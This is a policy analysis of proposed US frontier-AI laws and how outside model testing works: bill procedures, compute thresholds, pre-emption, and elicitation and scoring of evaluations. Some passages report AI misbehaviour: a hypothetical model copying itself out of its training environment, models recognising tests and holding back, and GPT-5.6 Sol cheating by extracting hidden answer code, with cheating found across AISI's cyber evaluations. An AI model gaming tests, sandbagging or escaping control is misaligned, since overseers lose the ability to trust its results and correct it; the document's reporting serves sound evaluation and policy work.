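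The FRONTIER Act clearly requires a compliance audit for large developers and an assessment of adequacy for the very largest, but no clause states that an outsider must test a new model before its release. A developer's plan must explain how it uses a third party to assess whether its models will cross its risk thresholds, but the bill leaves the choice of test, tester and timing largely open. A verifier would have a right of access to the company's systems and would have to name its benchmarks when applying for a licence, so a diligent one would probably run the models. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after a serious incident or a substantial change to a model.

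An audit can still catch things a test cannot. An outsider who examines one model for 30 days learns little about who can copy its weights, whether managers overruled the safety staff, or whether the company ran the tests it announced. California's law relies on companies to describe these things honestly, and the yearly audit would check whether they do.

### Emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act would give the government one way to stop a model. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use if any of these presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A verifier that found such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours.

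The Secretary could begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgement. Normally the company would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the Secretary could skip this step by explaining in writing why there was no time. The order could last at most 45 days. The company could apply for a hearing within ten days of receiving the order, before the Secretary or an official the Secretary appoints, and would get a decision within 30 days of applying. At the hearing, the government would have to share the information it relied on and show that adequate evidence supported the order.

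To keep the restriction in place, the Secretary would have to issue a final order with a written finding of fact. The order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it any number of times if a new finding justified each renewal. A company that disobeyed an order would face penalties of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who disobeyed wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

A company could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which could overturn it if it was arbitrary or unlawful. No court could review a provisional order on its merits before the final order, although a company could still challenge the law itself as unconstitutional. A model could therefore be off the market for more than six weeks before a judge looked at the evidence. Negotiators in the Senate have discussed a power to block releases under a court's supervision, which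 would give judges a larger role.

For a developer, an order under the bill would be a large improvement on the letter that Lutnick sent Anthropic in June. The order would have to describe the danger, the conditions for ending the restriction and any known remedy. It could also apply only to certain users or uses. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) cites the loss of Anthropic's two models as evidence that the government needs such intermediate options.

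The bill also tries to prevent a repetition by making this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The phrase "on the ground" is the weak point, because an official could rely on export control law, speak only of keeping sensitive technology from foreigners, and argue that the rule did not apply. A court would then have to decide whether that was the real reason.

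### One model under both bills

Suppose either bill is fully in force and Northlight, now a very large developer, finishes Lumen on day 0. It wants to start selling access on day 10. Northlight doesn't know that a persistent user can get Lumen to shut down a water utility's control software. The table assumes that the NSA's time limit starts when it receives access, and that everyone else uses all the time the law allows.

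| Day | American AI Security Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The NSA receives access to Lumen and its documents. Northlight's staff may start using Lumen. | Northlight's staff may start using Lumen. The verifier's continuing assessment covers this use. |
| 10 | Northlight must wait. | Northlight publishes its report and launches Lumen. |
| 30 | The NSA has found something worrying and extends its review. | The verifier discovers the problem and decides that its last favourable report no longer holds. |
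| 37 | The review continues. | The verifier's new report is due at Northlight and the Commerce Department. |
| 44 | The review continues. | Northlight's reply to the verifier is due. |
| 51 | The review continues. | The verifier's opinion on that reply is due. |
| 58 | The review continues. | Northlight's response to the Commerce Department is due. Lumen has been on sale for 48 days. |
| 60 | The NSA recommends a stronger filter, and Northlight must install it before launch. If the NSA has not finished, Northlight may launch Lumen as it is. | Lumen remains on sale, with whatever changes Northlight has chosen to make. |

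The right-hand column changes if the verifier decides on day 30 that the danger is imminent. It must then alert the Secretary by day 33. If the Secretary issues a provisional order the same day, Lumen goes off the market after 23 days on sale. Northlight has until day 43 to apply for a hearing and should have a decision by day 73. The order lapses on day 78 unless a final one has replaced it. It may be hard to establish that the danger is "imminent", which the bill defines as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. Northlight's lawyer would point out that nobody had attacked a utility or was known to be planning to.

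Even if Lumen were harmless, the American AI Security Act would have delayed it by at least 20 days had the NSA used its first month, and by 50 had it also used the extension. The FRONTIER Act would not have delayed it.

The comparison reverses if the danger appears earlier. Suppose Lumen, three weeks before it is finished, breaks out of its training environment and copies itself to an outside server. Under the FRONTIER Act, Northlight would have 72 hours to report the loss of control, and the Secretary could halt the training if the danger was imminent. Under the American AI Security Act, as MeriTalk describes it, the NSA would have no role yet. That bill ensures that competent testers examine every covered model, but only at the end. The FRONTIER Act also covers training and internal use, but the government can intervene there only after somebody has noticed a problem.

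### The override of state law

Under the June draft, federal law would have overridden, or pre-empted, state laws on how companies build AI models, but states could still have regulated how people use them. The pre-emption would have lapsed after three years, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026). Saxena calls pre-emption the provision that drew the most opposition. Trahan's office told him that it would override a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, and parts of another on marking AI-generated content.

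The override in the FRONTIER Act as introduced is narrower, but it has no expiry date. It covers what developers disclose about catastrophic risk, who audits or tests them for it, and which related incidents they report to the authorities. States could not adopt or enforce a law on these subjects that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers. "New" could mean any duty that federal law does not contain, or only duties that states create after the bill passes. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, which suggests the broader reading.

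The line between development and use is clear in simple cases. A state could require a doctor's approval before a hospital's AI system can refuse treatment, because that rule binds the hospital. It could not make Northlight let state scientists test Lumen before release, since that would regulate the developer. Nor could it ban the sale of untested models to its residents, because the bill also bars states from requiring developers to obtain certification before release. States would keep their general laws, such as those on fraud, and rules that protect children from AI systems. They could also decide what their own agencies buy, so California could refuse to purchase any model that an outsider had not tested, and its budget is large enough for that to put real pressure on developers.

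States could not impose stricter testing requirements than Congress. If Congress required only audits and an incident later showed that audits were not enough, California could not add a test of its own, and Congress would have to pass another law. Supporters answer that frontier models are the same product in every state and that fifty different rules would add cost without adding much safety. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and a cosponsor, made that case for the June draft. The argument is stronger when the federal rule is at least as strict as the state rules it replaces, as this one mostly is on incident reports and audits. State attorneys general could also receive the companies' reports and sue those that broke the federal rules.

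### Other bills

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would put the Energy Department, which runs the national laboratories, in charge of testing advanced AI systems. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the department would have 90 days after enactment to start standardised evaluations, some of them classified, of how likely these systems are to cause "adverse AI incidents". A developer could deploy an advanced system only if it took part and handed over the information the department requested. But the bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a model that had performed badly in the tests. The results would help Congress decide what permanent rules to write. Hawley called the bill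 "pretty modest" in Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*.

The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would not require testing. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to act, according to Lieu's office in *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). This overlaps with the emergency power that the FRONTIER Act gives to the Commerce Department. If Congress passed both bills as written, Homeland Security's orders could be unenforceable in the emergencies they were meant for, because the FRONTIER Act claims to be the only procedure.

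### Prospects after the midterm elections

All these bills expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. The American AI Security Act had only just reached the House's Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees. The FRONTIER Act had been with Energy and Commerce since July. In September, Obernolte hoped a combined package would get a hearing in November and a floor vote in December, though he also called the process "frustratingly slow".

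Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they won at least 259 House seats, against 173 for Republicans, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. The results help Gottheimer, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI. The commission declined to support the June draft, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026), and its members will now be in the majority. Democrats also won full control of six more state governments, which gives the party another reason to dislike a law that limits what states can do.

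Even with a majority, Democrats would need at least four Senate Republicans to agree, because most bills need 60 votes there to overcome a filibuster. If the president vetoed a bill, Congress could override him only with two-thirds of each chamber. With every member voting, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

Gottheimer's bill comes close to the licensing that President Trump's June order disclaimed, so he may well veto it. But the order may not reliably predict what he would sign, given how his Commerce Department then treated Anthropic. The FRONTIER Act seems easier for him to accept because it has a Republican lead sponsor, requires no approval before release, and overrides the kind of state laws he has told federal agencies to challenge. However, it would also stop him from acting against a dangerous model by other means. A compromise might combine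 the two bills, with Republicans accepting an NSA review and Democrats accepting some limit on state law. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, thinks disclosure and third-party audits could pass soonest because large developers and safety advocates already support them.

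## Which models would have to be tested?

A law can select models for testing by how much computation was used to train them, how large the developer is, what the models can do, or how close they come to the best current models. Most laws and proposals combine two of these criteria. A computation threshold covers some large but harmless models and misses small dangerous ones. Using ability instead avoids that mistake, but someone has to examine a model to find out whether the law applies to it.

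### Computing power

The most common criterion is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California, New York and Illinois set their threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. The FRONTIER Act uses the same figure, and so does Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, under which only Congress could approve a change, according to Biometric Update.

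A developer can estimate a model's compute before training starts with a short formula:

C = 6ND

In the formula C = 6ND, C is the compute in FLOP, D is the number of tokens (short words or pieces of longer ones) in the training data, and N is the number of active parameters, the weights the model uses to process each token. The 6 is there because, for every token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. Many models use only some of their weights at a time, so a model with 2 trillion parameters that uses 400 billion for each token counts as 400 billion.

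Meta's Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, all of them active, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is nearly four times the EU's threshold but well under half the American one.

Suppose that Northlight pre-trains its model Lumen, which has 400 billion active parameters, on 40 trillion tokens. The compute is 9.6 × 10^25, just short of the American threshold of 10^26. Northlight then uses another 10^25 on reinforcement learning, which brings the total to 1.06 × 10^26 and puts Lumen over the threshold, provided that the law counts post-training. The U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act does, because it adds "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification" to the original run. California's law has similar wording.

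Northlight might still dispute which computing counts in reinforcement learning. A model first generates many attempts at a task, using about two operations per parameter for each token, and the developer then trains it on some of them. If Lumen generates 8 trillion tokens of attempts and Northlight trains it on 1.5 trillion of those, generating the attempts takes 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP and training on them takes 3.6 × 10^24. If only the training counted, Lumen's total would be 9.96 × 10^25 FLOP, and the law would not cover it. The FRONTIER Act covers computing "for" reinforcement learning, which suggests that both parts count, but a regulation should make this explicit.

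The European Commission's (2025) guidelines allow developers to estimate training compute from a model's architecture, as above, or from the hardware used. For the hardware estimate, a developer multiplies the number of chips by the useful operations each performs per second and the number of seconds they ran. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second for 100 days perform about 3.5 × 10^25 in total. A regulator can compare the two estimates, which makes it harder for a company to report a false figure.

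### The developer's size

The state laws' main duties apply only to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 FLOP and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The revenue condition exempts universities and start-ups, and an accountant can check it, but a company's revenue doesn't measure how dangerous its models are.

A laboratory that spends $2 billion of its investors' money on research every year but has no customers would not count as a large developer under the state laws, however powerful its models were. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the June draft in the House also had a $500 million revenue threshold. The FRONTIER Act lowered this to $50 million and added a requirement of at least $1 billion in AI spending, both measured over three years. Developers must meet both conditions,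 so a laboratory without revenue would still be exempt from the duties of a large developer.

Two proposals would close this gap by covering developers that meet either a revenue or a spending threshold, so a laboratory without customers would be covered if it spent enough. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) would cover developers of models above 10^25 FLOP that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic had earlier suggested a revenue threshold of around $100 million, in *The need for transparency in frontier AI*. In May 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed thresholds of $500 million in AI revenue or $100 million a year spent on computing power to train frontier models (CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*).

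### Ability and distance from the frontier

The president's June 2026 order selects models by their hacking skill, regardless of how much computation was used to train them, so a small model can qualify. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the order's thresholds are secret, which may let the government widen or narrow its review without telling the public.

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed a broader definition in July. His bill (U.S. Senate (2026)) covers any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health. It makes sense to include models that "could be modified", because someone can strip the safeguards from a model or train it further. But the phrase could describe almost any capable model, and nobody can be sure what a model might do after modification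 without modifying and testing it. A legislature could make an ability test cheaper by requiring a short screening of many models and a full examination only of those that scored high.

Other proposals compare each model with the best ones available. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed tests for every "frontier-class" model, with an exemption for start-ups and academic systems, according to TechCentral. The framework that the White House showed companies in August also seems to compare models. It covers closed American models whose hacking skill is "state of the art" on performance benchmarks, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a summary of American press reports by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Companies and officials may disagree about what that means, although people familiar with the matter expected models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to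 qualify. The administration has not published the framework, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

A moving line keeps the number of tests manageable and puts scarce testers to work on new abilities, when defenders are least prepared. But a model can still be dangerous after better ones appear. A 2027 model that could break into computer networks as well as Mythos Preview could in April 2026 might be far behind the frontier, yet it could do more harm than Mythos Preview did, because Anthropic gave that model only to selected partners and a trailing developer might release its own to everyone. This objection is weaker the more software defenders have repaired in the meantime.

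The table shows how each dividing line would apply to a hard case, in which a start-up with little money trains a small open-weight model that is dangerously good at hacking.

| Rule or proposal | What it covers | Would it cover the start-up's model? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP, plus others that the Commission designates | Only if the Commission designated it |
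| California, New York and Illinois | Models above 10^26 FLOP; main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Models above 10^26 FLOP; main duties for developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | No |
| Anthropic's proposal | Developers of models above 10^25 FLOP with more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or $1 billion in annual research spending | No |
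| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Developers that spend $100 million a year on training compute or earn $500 million a year from AI | No |
| Warner's bill | Models that perform, or could perform after modification, at a dangerous level | Yes |
| June order and August framework | Closed American models with "state-of-the-art" hacking skill | No, because its weights are open |
| Hassabis's proposal | Frontier-class models, open or closed, from any country | Probably not, because start-ups are exempt |

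### Why compute has become a weaker guide to danger

Training compute was a fair proxy for ability while developers improved their models mainly by making them bigger and training them on more text, but that had changed by 2025. In September 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally weaker model, because OpenAI had put more effort into post-training. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it presented a chart showing that reinforcement learning had used about as much compute as pre-training. Reinforcement learning can concentrate on one skill, such as writing code, so two models with the same total compute may differ greatly in their ability to attack a computer network.

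A developer can also copy ability from a larger model, a process called distillation. In January 2025 Niklas Muennighoff, then at Stanford University, and his colleagues took an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters and trained it on 1,000 questions and worked reasoning from one of Google's models. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips. The resulting model beat an early version of OpenAI's first reasoning model at competition mathematics. The team then made the model keep reasoning when it would otherwise have stopped, and its score on one mathematics exam rose from 50 to 57 per cent. The extra computation happened while the model was answering questions, so a law that counts training compute would not include it.

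New York's legislature tried to deal with distillation in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, which also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million worth of computing. A developer who distils a model in 26 minutes spends far less than that. The EU's law counts the computation a developer uses to generate synthetic training data, but this may be a small fraction of what it took to train the larger model.

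Better algorithms have a similar effect. If they halve the compute needed for a given ability each year, one that takes 10^26 FLOP in 2026 will take only 2.5 × 10^25 in 2028. Anthropic acknowledges that dangerous models may become cheaper to train and that the law may then need a threshold based on ability. The FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary to consider algorithmic progress when reviewing the thresholds every two years, but allows them only to be raised. This protects small companies from new duties as computing gets cheaper, but the government would need a new law to lower the thresholds if dangerous models also became cheaper to train.

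In Europe, the complaint is that the compute threshold is too low. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably cross 10^25 FLOP within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. The AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and dozens of models can hardly all meet that definition. A single compute threshold can therefore be too low to identify the most advanced models and still too high to catch every dangerous one.

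The second problem is clearest with biological models. In September 2025 researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford reported that they had used Evo, a family of models trained on DNA, to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the designs worked in the laboratory. These viruses don't infect people, but the method might one day help someone design ones that do. The largest Evo model has 40 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, so training used about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a quarter of the EU's threshold.

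US policymakers have tried to include such models. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, set a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which the largest Evo model would have crossed. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* named models designed for biology, chemistry or hacking, but applied its general threshold of 10^26 to them, about 45 times the compute used to train the largest Evo model. The FRONTIER Act covers only models "designed for generality of output", so it would exclude a specialised biological model of any size.

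Supporters of compute thresholds can reply that no other measure is available as early or is as hard to dispute. When a developer reserves chips, months before there is a model to test, it knows roughly how much compute it will use. A model's ability is much easier to dispute. Amazon, Anthropic and the government could not agree on how serious one jailbreak of Fable 5 was, even though the model was already finished.

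This justifies using compute as a first filter, but not as the only one. The EU sensibly allows for the compute threshold's mistakes. A developer whose model is above the threshold can try to show that the model, exceptionally, does not pose a systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it because of its abilities or its number of users.

### Modified models

Developers and their customers change models all the time, so a law has to specify which changes require a new test. In the EU, the answer depends on who makes the change. If the original developer trains a model further, it is still the same model under the Commission's guidelines, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), and the developer's duties continue. Another company that modifies the model using more than a third of the original training compute takes on a developer's duties, but only for its modification.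 If that company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it can use a threshold of a third of 10^25 floating-point operations for a model with systemic risk, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*.

A third of Llama 3.1's training compute would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to train a new model that would itself cross the EU's line. Someone who removes Llama's safeguards with a few hours of extra training uses far less. Regulators can still judge a significant change case by case (Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025)), but in practice the original developer has to anticipate such changes before it releases the weights.

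The FRONTIER Act uses the term "substantial modification" for a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as adding a feature, letting customers fine-tune it or releasing its weights. The term covers changes that involve no training. If Northlight let Lumen operate its customers' computers, the weights would stay the same but Lumen could do much more damage. The definition is somewhat circular, though, because it includes only changes that require a new risk assessment. The Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to write clearer criteria.

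The definition of "substantial modification" matters even more under the American AI Security Act, because each one would send the model back to the NSA for 30 days or more. If Northlight updated Lumen every month and every update counted, Lumen would always be under review, and the company might delay safety fixes to avoid the wait. But Northlight could submit a modest model in January and add dangerous abilities in March without another review if almost nothing counted.

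Anthropic's framework suggests a better trigger, although the company proposes it for publishing a system card rather than for outside testing. A developer would have to publish a system card when a model becomes generally available if the model is materially more capable than the developer's earlier models in a dangerous area or has materially weaker safeguards than a comparable model. A law on testing could use the same two conditions. The developer would need to run a quick check after each change to know whether the model met either condition.

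### Open-weight and foreign models

The case for testing before release is strongest for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them once they are released. The EU exempts free and open-source models from some of its rules unless they pose systemic risk (CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*). By contrast, White House officials told American companies on 4 August 2026 that the voluntary tests would leave out open-weight models, including those of their Chinese rivals (The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*).

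The exemption came weeks after the Chinese start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3, one of a series of open models that rivalled leading American ones. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI. The exemption also has a practical reason, because a voluntary American programme has little to offer a Chinese developer, and testing only American open models would put those models at a disadvantage. But it is hard to defend on safety grounds, because an American company that keeps its weights private and can switch its model off faces a review, while a company that gives its weights away does not. Officials might still review an open-weight model later if its abilities jumped, according to Xinhua, but by then people would already have copies.

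Amodei has called for mandatory reviews of both open and closed models. Hassabis also wants his proposed tests to apply to both, whatever the developer's country, but TechCentral notes that he does not explain how an American body would make Chinese companies take part.

The EU's AI Act already applies to developers that put models on the EU market, wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*). This gives regulators leverage over companies that sell services in Europe. A developer that has no European business and posts its weights online has much less to lose by ignoring them. Regulators could put pressure on the cloud companies and websites that offer the model, but people could still share copies.

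Governments can also control who uses a foreign model. Gottheimer's China FIREWALL Act would ban Chinese open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them, according to MeriTalk. That would protect federal offices from a flawed or malicious model, but it would not stop a criminal from using the same model against a hospital. Testers can, however, examine an open-weight model without the developer's permission. CAISI evaluated the Chinese company DeepSeek's models in 2025. Such a test comes too late to prevent the release, but it can show defenders what to expect.

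### Models that stay inside the company

A company may train a model and never release it. The EU's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*. A model that a company intended to use only for its own research would probably fall outside the EU's rules for general-purpose models, however much compute it took to train. The FRONTIER Act is broader because it covers models "made available or used" in commerce, while Gottheimer's bill and the June order apply only at release.

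A rule that applies only at release leaves a large gap when developers use distillation. Suppose Northlight trains a giant model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, keeps it in-house, and uses its answers to train a smaller model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, which it sells. If the rule covers only released models above 10^26 FLOP, neither model has to be tested, because the giant one is never released and the smaller one is below the threshold. Customers could still get much of the giant model's capability through the smaller one.

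### Covering developers instead of models

One response to these problems is to regulate companies instead of trying to define which models are dangerous. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, made this case in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. They suggested that the law could apply to companies that spend very large sums on AI research and development, for example $1 billion a year. The duties would cover the company's general conduct, including how it protects its model weights, uses its models internally and decides what to release.

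Northlight could not escape such a law by distilling a smaller model, keeping its training just below a compute threshold, or using its best model only in-house. This approach also suits the audits in the FRONTIER Act, which mostly examine a company's conduct. The bill counts the revenue and spending of affiliates together, so Northlight could not avoid the threshold by splitting into five small companies.

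A cheap but dangerous model from a small developer would still escape testing, and this gap will matter more as training costs fall. A law that covers the whole company also doesn't determine which of its models an outsider should test. A large developer may produce hundreds of checkpoints and variants in a year, most of them no more dangerous than its existing products, and testing them all would waste the testers' time.

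A testing law could therefore use spending to decide which companies it covers, and the models' abilities to decide which ones need a full test. Each company would screen all its new models, including internal ones, and submit any that showed a material gain in a dangerous area. A regulator would need the power to check those screenings and to add a model from a smaller developer. States might adopt such a rule before Congress does. Ziosi writes that California, in carrying out SB 53, still has to decide which companies the law should cover. From January 2027, a state agency must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions.

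## What happens in a test, and what can its result show?

An outside test can prove that a model is dangerous much more easily than it can prove that the model is safe. If an evaluator gets a model to break into a well-defended network even once, the model has that ability. If the evaluator fails, the model may lack the ability, but the evaluator may also have made too few attempts or given the model poor tools, or the model may have recognised the test and held back.

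### Access and the choice of risks

A test begins with an agreement on what access the testers will have. The most basic is through an API, an online connection that lets them send requests and read the answers, much as a customer would. Developers may also provide a version without safeguards, like Anthropic's helpful-only Mythos Preview. Testers may also see the model's reasoning trace, the text in which it works through a problem before answering, which can help them tell whether it failed at a task or never seriously tried. Testers who had the weights could train the model further on dangerous tasks, as someone who stole them might, or study its internal calculations. Details of the training also help, since a model that saw the test questions in training may score well without having the skill being tested.

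METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI models carry out long tasks, got several of these things when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR (2026) reports receiving the finished model, a "railfree" version without the usual restrictions, the raw reasoning traces, a guide to setting up OpenAI's coding tools, and answers to written questions about the model's risks. METR used the model through an API, so the weights stayed with OpenAI.

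Small gaps in access can limit what testers learn. Apollo Research, an evaluator that specialises in deception by AI models, tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in September. It wanted to know whether Astra recognised tests more often than earlier models did, but it had never seen the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's immediate predecessor, so it had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5.

Evaluators can't test for everything, so most concentrate on cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Hacking is the easiest to measure, because a computer can check whether the model retrieved a protected file. Testers can't ask a model to make a pathogen, so in biology they rely on substitutes such as knowledge questions. Some systems already outperform researchers with doctorates on these, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed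 body*. But a good score doesn't show that a beginner could do the laboratory work with the model's help. For loss of control, testers stage a situation in which the model could deceive or sabotage its users, and watch what it does. For automated AI research, they give it programming and research tasks of increasing length.

METR mostly measured what GPT-5.6 Sol could do and spent less effort on whether it would misbehave, because METR thinks limited ability is still the main thing preventing a catastrophic loss of control. Its report therefore does not establish that the model would behave well.

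### Bringing out what the model can do

Elicitation is the effort testers make to get the best performance out of a model. They write its instructions, connect it to software tools and decide how much computation it may use. If they do this badly, the model gets a low score, and a determined attacker could get better performance out of it than the testers did.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI told the model to attack and let it use up to 100 million tokens in each attempt. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to complete the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared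 with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

The model was still making progress when it ran out of tokens, so AISI expects a larger budget would have produced a better result. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* puts the cost of a run of this size at about $85 with Opus 4.6, so a criminal group could easily pay for a larger one.

Small improvements at each step can also greatly raise the chance of completing a long attack. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent of one another, a model that completed 30 per cent of its attacks would succeed at about 96.3 per cent of individual steps, because 0.963^32 is roughly 0.3. Raising the success rate per step to 98.4 per cent would double the share of completed attacks to 60 per cent. A better software tool, added a month after the test, might achieve this without any change to the model's weights.

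A test's set-up can greatly change a model's score. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar games. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent under the standard conditions, which erased its reasoning after every move, and 99.9 per cent with a set-up that let it keep that reasoning. A rule that required testing for models scoring above 80 per cent would have covered GPT-6 Astra only under the second set-up.

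A test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. "The Last Ones" had no security staff trying to stop the intruder, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it had gained access to them. The model failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which represents an industrial plant. But it got stuck in the network's ordinary office computers, so the failure is weak evidence about whether it can attack industrial equipment.

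AISI then spent five months building a harder network, "Zero Energy", with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. It didn't expect any model released in 2026 to succeed. On 1 December it announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the fastest run cost about $50.

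AISI had misconfigured a router, which gave the models more access to internal systems than it intended, though they still had no passwords. It had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result didn't prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. AISI nevertheless described its findings as a minimum, because better tools, a bigger budget or human guidance could improve on them.

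When a model solves a test every time, the test can no longer measure how good the model is. The private evaluator Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on current commercial software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports large gains on easy, medium and hard challenges, but neither Astra nor the model it was compared with solved any in the hardest group, "elite", so the tests could still measure some further improvement.

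### Scoring

A grader has to decide what counts as success, and this can change the result by more than a factor of 20. METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 programming tasks, which take people anywhere from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. From the results METR calculates a "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time. In simplified form, it fits this curve to the successes and failures:

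P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here P is the chance that the model completes a task, t is how long the task takes a skilled person, b describes how steeply P falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which P is 1/2. If h is 10 hours and b is 1, the model would complete about 91 per cent of one-hour tasks and 33 per cent of 20-hour tasks.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting attempts that involved cheating as failures, as METR normally does, gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

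The estimates differ so much because the longest tasks largely determine where the curve falls to 50 per cent. If METR gives the model credit for cheating on those tasks, the curve barely falls within the range tested, and METR has to guess where it would reach 50 per cent. The 270-hour estimate is far longer than any task in the set. If METR discards the cheating attempts instead, it has no results for several long tasks. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 71-hour estimate ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. Even the standard method gave an interval of 5 to 40 hours.

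It isn't obvious which score a regulator should use. Counting it as a success when a model finds the answer key overstates the model's skill as a programmer, because the model hasn't shown that it can do the work. But finding the key may take some skill at hacking, which a regulator would also want to know about. METR considered none of its three figures robust. It relied partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities when it judged that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research.

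More than one model cheats on tests. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. Graders therefore have to read what the model did as well as count its successes, and the reading takes much longer when a single attempt can fill tens of millions of tokens.

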